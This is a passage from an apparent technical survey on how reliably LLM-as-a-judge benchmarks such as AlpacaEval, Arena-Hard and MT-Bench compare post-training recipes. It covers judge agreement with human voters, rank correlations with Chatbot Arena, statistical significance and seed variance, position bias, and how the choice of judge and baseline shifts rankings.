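The most important result for comparing recipes is that GPT-4 agreed with people less often when the two models were closer in quality. Agreement fell from nearly 100% when one model was far better to about 70% when the two were close, even with ties excluded. GPT-4 also became less consistent on close pairs. It gave the same verdict in both answer orders for 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, but for only 67.5% of those between GPT-3.5 and Claude. Two recipes applied to the same base model usually produce models of similar quality, so the average agreement rate overstates how well the judge will compare them.

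### AlpacaEval's judge and the crowd workers

AlpacaEval scored its judge and its human annotators by the same method. Four crowd workers compared answers to each of about 650 instructions. AlpacaEval checked each worker's verdict against the majority of the other three, and checked the judge's verdict against majorities of three workers in the same way. The GPT-4 judge of version 1 agreed with the majority 69.2% of the time, while a single worker did so 65.7% of the time. With chance agreement at 50%, these rates correspond to kappas of roughly 0.38 and 0.31.

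These figures are much lower than MT-Bench's 85%, partly because they include difficult comparisons and partly because the workers agreed less with each other. According to the documentation, crowd workers are often swayed by style, as automatic judges are, so part of the agreement may come from a shared bias.

The makers then separated two kinds of disagreement. A single worker differed from the majority of the other workers 34.3% of the time, which the makers treat as pure noise that would disappear with enough workers. The judge was more consistent, and over four runs, one verdict differed from the majority of the other three only 14.6% of the time. But the judge's most common verdict still differed from the workers' most common verdict in 28.4% of cases. The makers think this figure is somewhat too high, because four runs and four workers aren't enough to fully establish what either side's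 most common verdict would be. Even so, most of the judge's disagreement with people would remain however many times it was run. That disagreement cancels out of a comparison between two recipes only if it favours both about equally.

### Why published rank correlations range from 0.75 to 0.99

Rank correlations with Chatbot Arena look far more impressive than these percentages. Dubois and colleagues reported that length control raised AlpacaEval's correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, the highest of any automatic benchmark they knew of. Li and colleagues gave 98.6% for Arena-Hard. A year later, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, found much lower values for AlpacaEval. The figures come from different models and different versions of the human ranking:

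| Models | Arena ranking used | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38, early 2024 | Overall | 0.98 | – | – |
| 20, April 2024 | English prompts | 0.919 | 0.932 | 0.899 |
| The same 20 | Hard English prompts, with style control | 0.881 | 0.949 | 0.907 |
| 23, April 2025 | With style control | 0.746 | 0.905 | – |

The 0.98 correlation between length-corrected AlpacaEval and Arena is uncertain. In a bootstrap test, the improvement over AlpacaEval's uncorrected win rate had a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The improvement over MT-Bench, measured on 34 models instead of 38, had a p-value of 0.06. Dubois and colleagues also tried two other length corrections, which reached 0.95 and 0.96, and chose the published one partly for its correlation with Arena. The 0.98 is therefore not a fully independent test of the method. On Li and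 colleagues' twenty models, the same metric reached 0.919.

Arena-Hard's agreement with human voters varies with the human ranking used for comparison. For the same twenty models, its correlation is 0.932 with the ranking from all English prompts and 0.967 with the ranking from hard English prompts, which resemble Arena-Hard's own. When only the human ranking is adjusted for style, meaning answer length and markdown formatting, the correlation is 0.949. It reaches 0.986 when Li and colleagues adjust both rankings and use hard prompts, but their abstract reports the 98.6% without these conditions. That figure measures only how closely the judge and voters agree on the order of models on hard prompts after style adjustment, which is narrower than most readers will assume.

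Li and colleagues also report Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so Arena-Hard's tau of 0.80 means that it reverses 19 of the pairs in the ranking from all English prompts. Length-controlled AlpacaEval reverses 21 and MT-Bench 34. On hard prompts, with style control applied to both rankings, Arena-Hard reverses only six.

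Neither coefficient accounts for the uncertainty in a benchmark's scores. A benchmark that gives the better model a 60% chance of being ahead gets the same Spearman coefficient as one that gives it 90%. Li and colleagues added a stricter measure. A pair of models scores 1 if the benchmark and Arena both separate the two confidently and in the same order, −1 if they do so in opposite orders, and 0 if either cannot separate them confidently. The average over all pairs is 90.9% for Arena-Hard, 82.5% for AlpacaEval and 26.6% for MT-Bench. MT-Bench does poorly on this measure despite its Spearman coefficient of 0.90 because most of its score differences are too small to separate models confidently.

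### How a narrower range of models lowers the coefficient

Imagine a benchmark that makes the same small mistake throughout a ranking of twenty models. It swaps first and second place, third and fourth, and so on down to nineteenth and twentieth. Every model is one place out, so the sum of d² is 20 and

rho = 1 − (6 × 20) / (20 × 399) = 0.985

This coefficient is as high as the best figures in the literature, although the benchmark has reversed ten pairs of neighbours. With the same benchmark, it drops to 0.94 if a researcher evaluates only the best ten models, to 0.60 with the best four, and to −1 with the best two. When the models cover a wide range of ranks, the many easy pairs, such as first place against fifteenth, hide the mistakes between neighbours, and two competing recipes are often neighbours.

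Liu and colleagues' data show the same thing with real models. Their 23 models rank between 10th and 119th on Arena. Keeping only the twelve highest-ranked reduces the coefficient from 0.746 to about 0.34 for length-controlled AlpacaEval, and from 0.905 to about 0.62 for Arena-Hard. The other eleven models cover a similar number of places and still give about 0.71 and 0.89, so the narrower range does not fully explain the drop. This fits Liu and colleagues' suspicion that stronger models are harder to rank.

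Some of the ranking errors are large. Gemini 1.5 Flash has the highest length-controlled win rate of all 23 models, 57.0%, but is 41st on Arena. Gemma-2-9B has a higher win rate than Llama-3.1-405B, 44.9% to 39.2%, although the Gemma model is 74th on Arena and the Llama model is 22nd.

A high rank correlation is also weaker evidence about the judge than it seems. Liu and colleagues included IFEval, in which a program checks whether an answer obeys explicit instructions, such as format requirements. IFEval uses no judge and doesn't try to measure preference, yet under its more lenient scoring its correlation with Arena is 0.919, slightly above Arena-Hard's. Better models tend to do better at most things, so many kinds of test will put a varied set of models in roughly the right order. Recipes applied to one base model differ much less in overall ability, so ranking them correctly requires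 the judge to detect what people prefer.

### Judges and voters on recent models

Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, repeated both kinds of check with newer models. They used a set of 140,000 Arena comparisons that covers only recent, strong models, took the 20 models with the most votes, and drew 100 English prompts for each. They tested ten judges, including open models, commercial models, and newer models given the prompts from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

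The ten judges' kappa ranged from 0.08 to 0.17. If both sides are equally likely to win, that means agreement on 54% to 58.5% of comparisons, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. When the researchers re-judged 200 comparisons in English and French, their kappa with the original voters was 0.2. All ten judges scored below this, although Lushtaku and colleagues write that the judges outperform it. The gap is small, and the two samples differ. The low values probably reflect the difficulty of the task more than the quality of the judges, since a single user's choice between two good answers is hard for anyone to predict.

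The Spearman coefficients ran from 0.48 to 0.78, with wide 95% intervals. The highest, for DeepSeek-V3.2, had an interval from 0.47 to 0.92. Gemma-4-31B, one of the two best judges by kappa, scored 0.72, with an interval from 0.36 to 0.91. Twenty models of similar strength are too few to show which judge ranks best. Kappa, which draws on about 2,000 comparisons, rose steadily with size in one family of judges, from 0.12 for Qwen3.5-9B to 0.15 for the 122B version, while Spearman's coefficient fell from 0.75 to 0.69 between the same two judges.

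Lushtaku and colleagues also used their preferred judge to estimate Elo ratings for the 20 models. These estimates differed from ratings based on human votes by an average of 54 points. A model with a true lead of 54 points would win 58% of votes, so an error of this size could easily reverse the order of two models that users find nearly equal.

### Is Chatbot Arena a sound yardstick?

All these rank correlations treat Arena's ranking as correct. Dubois and colleagues call it a "silver standard" because internet users may reward surface features over qualities that are harder to check, such as factual accuracy. Liu and colleagues use it for lack of a better alternative. *The Leaderboard Illusion* questioned whether the site had measured all companies' models on equal terms. It examined data on about 2 million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of its authors work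 at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

The main finding of "The Leaderboard Illusion" is that companies could privately test several unreleased variants of a model on Chatbot Arena under false names, look at the scores and publish only the one they chose. The paper counts 27 such variants from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic labs.

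Publishing only the best of several scores biases the result upward even if no variant is better than another. Suppose ten variants are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. A single rating is correct on average, but the highest of the ten will average about 15 points too high. If the variants differ, the company can also pick the one that Arena's users like most.

The size of the effect is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in a summary, but about 50 points from twenty in the main text. Arena replied that the gain depends on how much variation between variants the simulation assumes. It estimates the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the bias disappears as new votes come in after release. Arena attributes any larger gain to choosing a better model, and considers helping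 companies do so a proper use of a benchmark. This is a good answer to the charge that the scores are false, but it doesn't address the complaint about fairness, because a company with 27 attempts can fit its model to Arena's users more closely than a company with one.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a live test in which two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, scored 1,052 and 1,069 on Arena, with four other models in between. Two different variants of the 32B model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Arena objected that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is correct, and the intervals of the 32B variants overlap as well. But the order of models a few places apart on Arena can therefore be arbitrary, and no benchmark can be expected to reproduce it. Arena's own noise is part of the reason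 rank correlations among close models fall short of 1.

Arena also showed some companies' models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of all comparisons, against 3.3% for Reka, a small start-up. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI together received 39.6% of all the data. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to give users a better experience. It also disputed the paper's figure of under 9% for open models, saying their share was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because the paper's figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the paper's 29.7% for models that publish just their weights brings the total to nearly 39%.

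Unequal exposure makes the ratings of rarely shown models less precise, but does not in itself push them up or down. It also gives the favoured companies more user prompts to train on. Removing models can do more damage to the ranking. "The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The Bradley-Terry method can compare two models that were never paired directly only through a chain of shared opponents, and removals weaken those chains.

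Arena denied favouring anyone. It said any company could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, its policy had been public since March 2024, and it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. But it promised to mark retired models clearly. It also said that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release.

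The direct evidence of private testing dates from early 2025, a year after the Arena rankings used to calculate AlpacaEval's 0.98 and Arena-Hard's 0.93. It is more relevant to Liu and colleagues' comparison, which uses Arena's ranking of 18 April 2025. Lushtaku and colleagues calculated their kappas from individual votes, which a company cannot inflate by choosing which score to publish.

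## How small a difference between two models the benchmarks can detect

Suppose recipe A's model wins 33% of its AlpacaEval comparisons and recipe B's wins 30%. Before asking why A is better, a researcher needs to know how often two equally good recipes would produce a three-point gap.

### What changes from one run to the next

A recipe's score can vary for several reasons. The benchmark's prompts are only a sample of the possible prompts, and another sample would suit the two models differently. The tested model usually picks its words partly at random, so its answers change from run to run. The judge may reverse its verdict on the same two answers. Training also involves chance. A random seed sets, for example, the order of the training data, so the same recipe run with two seeds produces two different models.

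*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes data noise, which comes from the choice of prompts, from prediction noise, which comes from randomness in a model's answers. Data noise affects even a model that always answers a given question the same way. If such a model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, its score on another 100 questions from the same source would typically differ by about five, so another model's score of 52 is no evidence that it is better.

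AlpacaEval's PyPI page defines the benchmark's standard error as that of the average preference over the instructions. Each preference comes from one sampled answer and one verdict, so the standard error includes randomness in answering and judging as well as the choice of instructions. It can't include variation between training seeds, because all 805 answers come from a single trained model. The same is true of Arena-Hard's bootstrap intervals.

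Re-running the judge measures only the judge's randomness, which seems small when averaged over a whole benchmark. LMSYS had GPT-4 Turbo judge the same GPT-3.5 answers three times on Arena-Hard and got scores of 23.05%, 22.93% and 22.75%. Reporting that spread as the error of the score would make the benchmark look about ten times as precise as it is.

### The standard error of a win rate

If every verdict is a win or a loss, a win rate p measured on n prompts has the standard error

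SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 805 prompts, the standard error is 1.62 points for a win rate of 30% and 1.66 points for 33%. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.62² + 1.66²), or about 2.3 points. Dividing the three-point gap by this gives z = 1.3, which is not significant. By convention, a difference is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens by chance in 5% of comparisons between equally good models.

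But the results are not independent, because both models answered the same prompts and faced the same baseline answers. A prompt on which the baseline did badly is easy for both. If r is the correlation between the two models' verdicts, the standard error of the difference becomes

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

With r = 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 1.64 points, and z rises to 1.8. At that correlation, both models beat the baseline on about 166 prompts and both lose on about 464, so these prompts don't help show which model is better. On the remaining 174, A alone wins 99 and B alone wins 75. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any of these 174 prompts, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

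The correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable assumption. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests and found that the variance of the paired difference was usually close to the variance of a single model's scores, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. Most of those tests have answer keys, so the correlation for judged chat answers could differ. Researchers who keep the verdict on each prompt can calculate it for their own data.

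For AlpacaEval 2, the formula gives an upper limit on the standard error, because the judge's preferences are fractions such as 0.8, and numbers between 0 and 1 with a given average vary most when each is either 0 or 1. Meng and colleagues report a standard error of 1.4 points for a raw win rate of 40.5%, where the formula gives 1.7. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (Li and Xu, 2026) used Llama-3.3-70B as the judge instead, and a win rate of 56.2% had a standard error of 1.75 points. That is exactly the formula's value, so that judge's preferences were probably all 0 or 1. If standard errors were a fifth smaller than the formula gives, as in Meng and colleagues' results, the gap between 30% and 33% would be significant in a paired test but still not in an unpaired one.

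On Arena-Hard, which has fewer prompts (500), the same two win rates give z = 1.0 if the results are independent and 1.4 if they are paired. These figures are approximate because Arena-Hard collects two verdicts per prompt and gives large wins extra weight.

The standard error of an MT-Bench score depends on how much the grades vary. If a model's average grades on the 80 questions have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of its score is 2/√80 = 0.22. Treating the 160 individual grades as independent would make the error look smaller than it is, because each follow-up depends on the first answer. The table gives the smallest difference that would be significant on each benchmark.

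| Benchmark | Assumptions | Unpaired | Paired, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 805 prompts, win rates near 30% | 4.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Arena-Hard | 500 prompts, win rates near 30% | 5.8 points | 4.1 points |
| MT-Bench | 80 questions, standard deviation of 2 marks | 0.62 marks | 0.44 marks |

A true difference of exactly this size would be missed half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference on AlpacaEval, two recipes must differ by about 6.5 points in an unpaired comparison or 4.6 in a paired one.

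Pairing adds no expense, but leaderboards make it difficult because they print one error bar per model, which describes the uncertainty in that model's comparison with the baseline. Two recipes may produce similar models that both differ greatly from GPT-4 Turbo, and Wang points out that no single error bar per model can show this. Researchers can also reduce the noise by averaging results over several answers to each prompt. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that pairing and averaging together lower the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. For a judged benchmark, five answers per prompt would mean paying for five times as many judgments.

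### Separability depends on which models are compared

To measure how well a benchmark distinguishes between models, Li and colleagues use separability, the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Across the 190 pairs formed by twenty models, separability is 22.6% (43 pairs) for MT-Bench, 83.2% (158 pairs) for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 87.4% (166 pairs) for Arena-Hard. Chatbot Arena itself, with more than 10,000 votes per model, reaches 85.8%.

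A benchmark could separate every pair of models and still rank the wrong one higher. Li and colleagues' stricter measure, confidence agreement, therefore also compares the order with Arena's. The paper describes it as an average over all pairs, but Arena-Hard's reported 90.9% can't have been calculated that way. Arena separates only 85.8% of the pairs and the rest would count as 0, so no benchmark could score above 85.8%. The figure makes sense under the definition in LMSYS's launch post, which leaves out the pairs that Arena cannot separate. It therefore describes agreement only on pairs of models that human voters had already found clearly unequal.

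The twenty models range from Vicuna-33B, which scores 8.6% on Arena-Hard, to GPT-4 Turbo, which scores 82.6%. On the launch leaderboard, 22 of the 190 pairs are less than three points apart, and the intervals overlap in all 22. They overlap in only one of the other 168 pairs. So the 87.4% mostly reflects how far apart the chosen models were.

Recipes applied to the same starting model score much closer together. Meng and colleagues give Arena-Hard intervals for their nine methods, which form 36 pairs on each starting model. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 15 pairs (42%) have intervals that don't overlap, and the intervals of the four best methods (SimPO, R-DPO, DPO and IPO) all overlap one another. On the Mistral base model, 18 pairs have intervals that don't overlap, and 14 of them include SimPO or DPO. Those two methods score well above the weaker ones.

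Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal. When two 95% intervals of equal width just touch, the unpaired difference has z = 2.8, so requiring that intervals not overlap is stricter than an ordinary significance test. Arena-Hard's published intervals are also suspiciously narrow. SimPO's score of 33.8% has an interval from 32.0% to 35.9%, about two points each way, while the binary formula gives about four points each way for 500 prompts. Even if the two verdicts on each prompt were independent, the formula would give almost three points. The copied verdicts in the scoring code probably explain part of the difference.

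### Training the same recipe twice

None of these calculations includes variation from the training seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had been comparing recipes by single scores, then repeated training with the same data, settings and number of steps but different seeds. The model always chose its most likely next word, so any difference between runs had to come from training. The variation between runs was about twice the error that such comparisons usually quote.

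*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is the largest study with repeated seeds. It trained a 1.5B model with DPO and 19 of its variants, five times each, and tested the results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with fixed answers. Plain DPO averaged 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. With that much variation, two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than six points about 5% of the time.

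Testing 19 variants also creates 19 chances of a lucky result. The study therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so a variant needed a p-value below 0.0026. None beat DPO by that standard. ORPO came closest, 4.1 points ahead with a p-value of 0.013, which would have counted as significant in a paper that tested ORPO alone. SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. The need for repeated runs applies to chat benchmarks too, but the order of the methods may not carry over, because GSM8K is scored without a judge and the models trained on preference pairs made from its own practice problems.

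Changing the seed in the settings does not always change the training run. Li found that the first runs were identical whatever seed the settings specified, because of a fault in how the training software passed on the seed. A researcher who saw three matching scores could easily have concluded that the recipe was stable.

AlpacaEval has less evidence. Li and Xu retrained the best SimPO model with the original settings and got a length-controlled win rate of 51.9%, compared with the published 53.7%. They put the combined error of training and evaluation at about ±2.5 points. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) trains each variant with three seeds and reports the average AlpacaEval win rate plus or minus one standard deviation. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the true value could be anywhere from half to six times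 the estimate. If two recipes have three runs each, their averages must differ by about 2.3 standard deviations for the difference to be significant.

### Claimed gains and the noise around them

SimPO's advantage over DPO is a good test case because Meng and colleagues report standard errors and intervals with the scores. They give standard errors for the raw win rate but not for the length-controlled one.

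| Starting model | Gain in length-controlled win rate | Gain in raw win rate | Unpaired error of the raw gain | Gain on Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard intervals overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 6.4 | 8.3 | 1.6 | 6.2 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 5.3 | 9.9 | 1.9 | 4.7 | No |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 3.8 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 7.5 | No |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 | Yes |

On three of the four starting models, SimPO's lead is clearly larger than the noise from prompts, answers and judging. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gain in raw win rate is only 1.3 standard errors and the Arena-Hard gain is well within the noise, so the evidence for SimPO there depends on the length adjustment. When Meng and colleagues later repeated this comparison with better preference data, SimPO and DPO had the same raw win rate, 47.5%.

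Retraining could change the result in any one row. If scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of two points, which is a guess based on the studies above, the length-controlled gain on Llama-3-8B-Instruct would have a z of about 1.3, and even the gain of 6.4 points would only just reach 2. But chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gain for SimPO on all four starting models. The average gain across them is 5.0 points, with a z of about 3 under the same assumption. This agreement across starting models is better evidence than the abstract's "up to 6.4 points", which is the largest gain.

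Tuning can also favour one method. Meng and colleagues tuned every method and report the best result for each. The search ranges they list allow 48 combinations of settings for SimPO and 12 for DPO. If a team chooses settings by benchmark score, a method tried with more settings has more chances to score well by luck.

Later papers often claim smaller gains. In one comparison, *ConfPO* (2025) reports a length-controlled win rate of 39.1%, up from 37.0% for SimPO, with a standard error of 1.7 points on each model's raw win rate. Using those standard errors, the gain has a z of 0.9 if the two scores are treated as independent and 1.2 if their correlation is 0.5, without accounting for variation from retraining. On Arena-Hard the score rises from 21.0% to 22.7%, which is the upper end of SimPO's interval. The interval printed for ConfPO, 15.1% to 18.0%, does not contain its score and must be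 a mistake. Gains this small may be real, but one training run per method can't establish them.

Li and Xu's method scored 49.0%, 2.9 points below the retrained SimPO's 51.9%. They described the two as comparable and the difference as probably random. A 2.9-point lead would deserve the same description.

Earlier results vary just as much in statistical strength. DPO's 11.2-point gain on AlpacaEval for the 7B Tülu 2 model is more than five standard errors, so chance variation in the prompts or judging cannot explain it. Zephyr's rise from 6.64 to 7.00 on MT-Bench is only 1.1 standard errors in an unpaired comparison, or 1.6 in a paired one, if grades vary as much as assumed above.

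### Reporting an error that means something

Papers now report error estimates more often, but sometimes only in general terms. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) says that its standard errors are typically between 1% and 2%. Readers can use that range to reject a one-point gain as within the error, but not to run a paired test.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends a bootstrap that follows the design of the comparison. To compare two recipes, a researcher resamples whole prompts instead of single verdicts, keeps both models' results for each prompt together, and recalculates the difference each time. This accounts for the correlation between the two models' results on the same prompt without a formula. The bootstrap treats the two trained models as fixed, so measuring the effect of the training seed requires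 more training runs.

A narrow interval can also surround the wrong number, because the judge's win rate isn't the human one. Fiedler describes a judge by two rates: q₁, how often it picks the model's answer when people prefer it, and q₀, how often it rejects the answer when people do too. If both rates are the same for two models, then

judge's gap = (q₁ + q₀ − 1) × human gap

If a judge is right 65% of the time in both cases, the factor is 0.3, and the 3.2-point gap needed for significance on AlpacaEval corresponds to almost 11 points of human preference. A recipe could therefore be noticeably better for users without scoring significantly higher on the benchmark.

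*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes correcting judged scores for the judge's errors and reporting the remaining uncertainty, which requires a set of human-labelled answers. Fiedler shows that measuring the judge's error rates on one model's answers and reusing them for another can reverse a result, giving a confident estimate in the wrong direction. In a test on biology questions, Mistral Large was a much worse judge of Gemma 3 12B's answers than of Qwen 2.5 7B's, with a factor in the correction formula of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Fiedler therefore advises measuring the error rates separately for each model, and treating near-ties with caution even when the rates look similar.

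## How the choice of judge, baseline and prompt changes the ranking

Repeated runs can show that recipe A's lead over recipe B is not due to chance, but only under the settings used in those runs. A different judge, baseline, judging prompt or answer order could have been just as reasonable. If A leads under only one set of these choices, its lead partly reflects the benchmark's design.

### The order of the two answers

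Position bias is easy to measure because only the order has to change. Zheng and colleagues' test on pairs of similar GPT-3.5 answers, in which GPT-4 was consistent 65% of the time, also covered two other judges:

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favours the first answer | Favours the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

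Claude-v1's bias was partly a preference for the label "Assistant A". Renaming the assistants raised its consistency to 56.2% and made it favour the second answer more often than the first.

Those pairs were unusually hard, since both answers came from the same model. But a newer judge did no better on ordinary benchmark comparisons. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o compare 15 models' answers with those of the usual baselines, and its verdict changed with the order of the answers in 58.3% of cases on AlpacaEval and 50.7% on Arena-Hard. They suggest that some answers were too similar for an objective preference and that in other cases the judge was guessing. Random guessing would change the verdict only half the time, so on AlpacaEval the judge must also have favoured one position. The official scores may be less affected, because Liu and colleagues used a different judge from the official one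 and a short prompt that asks for a verdict without reasoning.

Zheng and colleagues judged each pair of answers in both orders and counted a reversed verdict as a tie. This doubles the number of judgments and, at the reversal rates Liu and colleagues found, would turn more than half of the comparisons into ties. AlpacaEval randomizes the order instead, which requires no extra judgments but leaves the error in each verdict. Zheng and colleagues also tried adding three examples of good judgments to the prompt. This raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, but each call cost four times as much, and the examples may have introduced new biases.

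Another approach is to train the judge itself. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on comparisons with varied answer order, length and formatting. Its agreement with human labels on one test set was 76.8%, up from 69.6% for the original model, but this result doesn't show how much of the gain came from reducing position bias.

Balancing the order of the answers makes the comparison fair, but it does not recover the information lost when position decides the verdict. If that happens on 58.3% of prompts, a model gets half a win on each of them regardless of what it writes. Its win rate must then lie between 29% and 71%, which shrinks the gaps between recipes.

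The order of the models seems to stay the same when Arena-Hard's design choices change. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) changed these choices one at a time in *Style Outweighs Substance*, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Dropping the second judgment of each pair, in which the two answers swap positions, had very little effect on the results.

### Replacing or combining judges

Changing the judge model has a much larger effect. Li and colleagues scored the same twenty models on Arena-Hard with four judges, and with a combination of two of them:

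| Judge | Separability | Spearman correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87.4% | 0.932 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.1% | 0.952 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 83.7% | 0.770 |
| Llama-3-70B | 81.6% | 0.705 |
| GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.5% | 0.965 |

With twenty models, a correlation of 0.705 means that a model is typically about 4.4 places from its Arena rank, compared with 1.8 places at 0.952 (both figures are root mean squares). Yet every judge separates more than 80% of the model pairs, so a judge can have narrow confidence intervals and still rank models in an order that voters would reject.

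A larger judge is not always better. In *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) tested Qwen2.5 judges of different sizes on 26 models. The rank correlation rose from 0.09 with the 0.5B judge to 0.82 at 3B and 0.90 at 32B, then fell to 0.88 at 72B. With the prompt they used, judges below 7B did no better than a rule that always picks the longer answer.

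Combining judges can cancel out some of their errors, including any preference for related models. The two-judge ensemble has the highest correlation in the table. But Li and colleagues built it from the two judges that already matched Arena best and tested it against the same Arena ranking, so part of its small gain over Gemini alone could be luck.

A panel can also be cheaper than one strong judge. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) averaged the scores of GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Command R, a model from the researchers' employer, Cohere. On Arena-Hard's prompts, the panel's ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.778 with Arena's, compared with 0.667 for GPT-4, and the panel cost a seventh to an eighth as much as GPT-4 Turbo. The gain in accuracy is smaller than the coefficients make it look, and less well established than the saving. If the ranking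 covers the nine models that the paper describes, the panel reverses four of the 36 pairs and GPT-4 reverses six.

### Why the baseline can decide the winner

Researchers who compare two recipes by their win rates against a baseline assume that the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that a judge that prefers A to the baseline and the baseline to B will also prefer A to B. A judge that weighs several qualities can violate this assumption.

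Suppose a judge prefers whichever answer is better on two of three criteria: accuracy, detail and clarity. Model A ranks first for accuracy, second for detail and third for clarity. On the same criteria, in that order, model B ranks second, third and first, and model C ranks third, first and second. A then beats B on accuracy and detail, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on detail and clarity.

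If this pattern holds on 60% of prompts and the reverse on the other 40%, the win rates are:

| Baseline | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 60% | C, A, B |
| B | 60% | 50% | 40% | A, B, C |
| C | 40% | 60% | 50% | B, C, A |

Each model comes first under one baseline and last under another, although neither the answers nor the judge's preferences have changed.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for cycles on AlpacaEval, where the judge prefers model A to B, B to C, and C to A. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, cycles appeared on 4.0% of prompts for three models of clearly different quality and on 8.5% for three similar ones. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the rate was above 20% for every set of models. Position bias caused many of the cycles, but some remained where GPT-4 Turbo's preferences did not depend on the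 order of the answers.

Xu and colleagues compared twenty models and, after averaging over both orders of presenting the answers, found no cycles across the whole benchmark in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Smaller inconsistencies remained, and they are enough to change a ranking. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o split their comparisons evenly, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. If the results were consistent, GPT-4 Turbo would also have won 68% against Opus, but it won 72%. GPT-4 Turbo therefore leads GPT-4o by four points when Opus is the baseline, but the two are level when GPT-4 Turbo is the baseline.

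When Xu and colleagues used each of the twenty models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. An average of 61% kept the same rank between any two baselines. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because a move of one place counts the same as a move of ten, and closely ranked models would sometimes change places by chance even with a perfectly transitive judge.

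The proposed remedy is a round-robin tournament in which every model is compared with every other. This raised the Kendall correlation between length-controlled AlpacaEval and Arena from 0.821 to 0.863, which means the two rankings disagree on the order of 13 of the 190 model pairs instead of 17. But adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 takes 19 sets of comparisons instead of one, although a version that picks opponents of similar strength needs only five.

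A baseline can also be too strong or too weak to rank other models reliably. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 baselines on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, the benchmark's 2025 version. They compared each ranking with one based on direct comparisons between all 231 pairs of models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, using the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B as the baseline reversed the order of 5 pairs relative to the direct comparisons. Using OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, reversed 21.

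o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so with o3 as the baseline, many of those prompts did not help rank the others. Averaged over all pairs of models, the two models in a pair got different verdicts on 45% of prompts with o3 as the baseline and on 61% with o3-mini, the best baseline by this measure. Suppose one recipe does better than another on 55% of the prompts where their verdicts differ. A researcher would need 617 such prompts for an 80% chance of detecting this in a one-sided test. That means about 1,010 prompts in total with o3-mini and 1,370 with o3, both more than the benchmark has.

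Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the baseline matters about as much as the judge. For each of five judges, Kendall correlation with Arena differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst baselines. When the judges compared every pair of models, the correlation differed by 0.18 between the best and worst judges. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the worst of 22 baselines will usually look worse than the worst of five judges. Still, the worst baseline in the main test was the strongest model, and benchmark designers often choose strong models as baselines.

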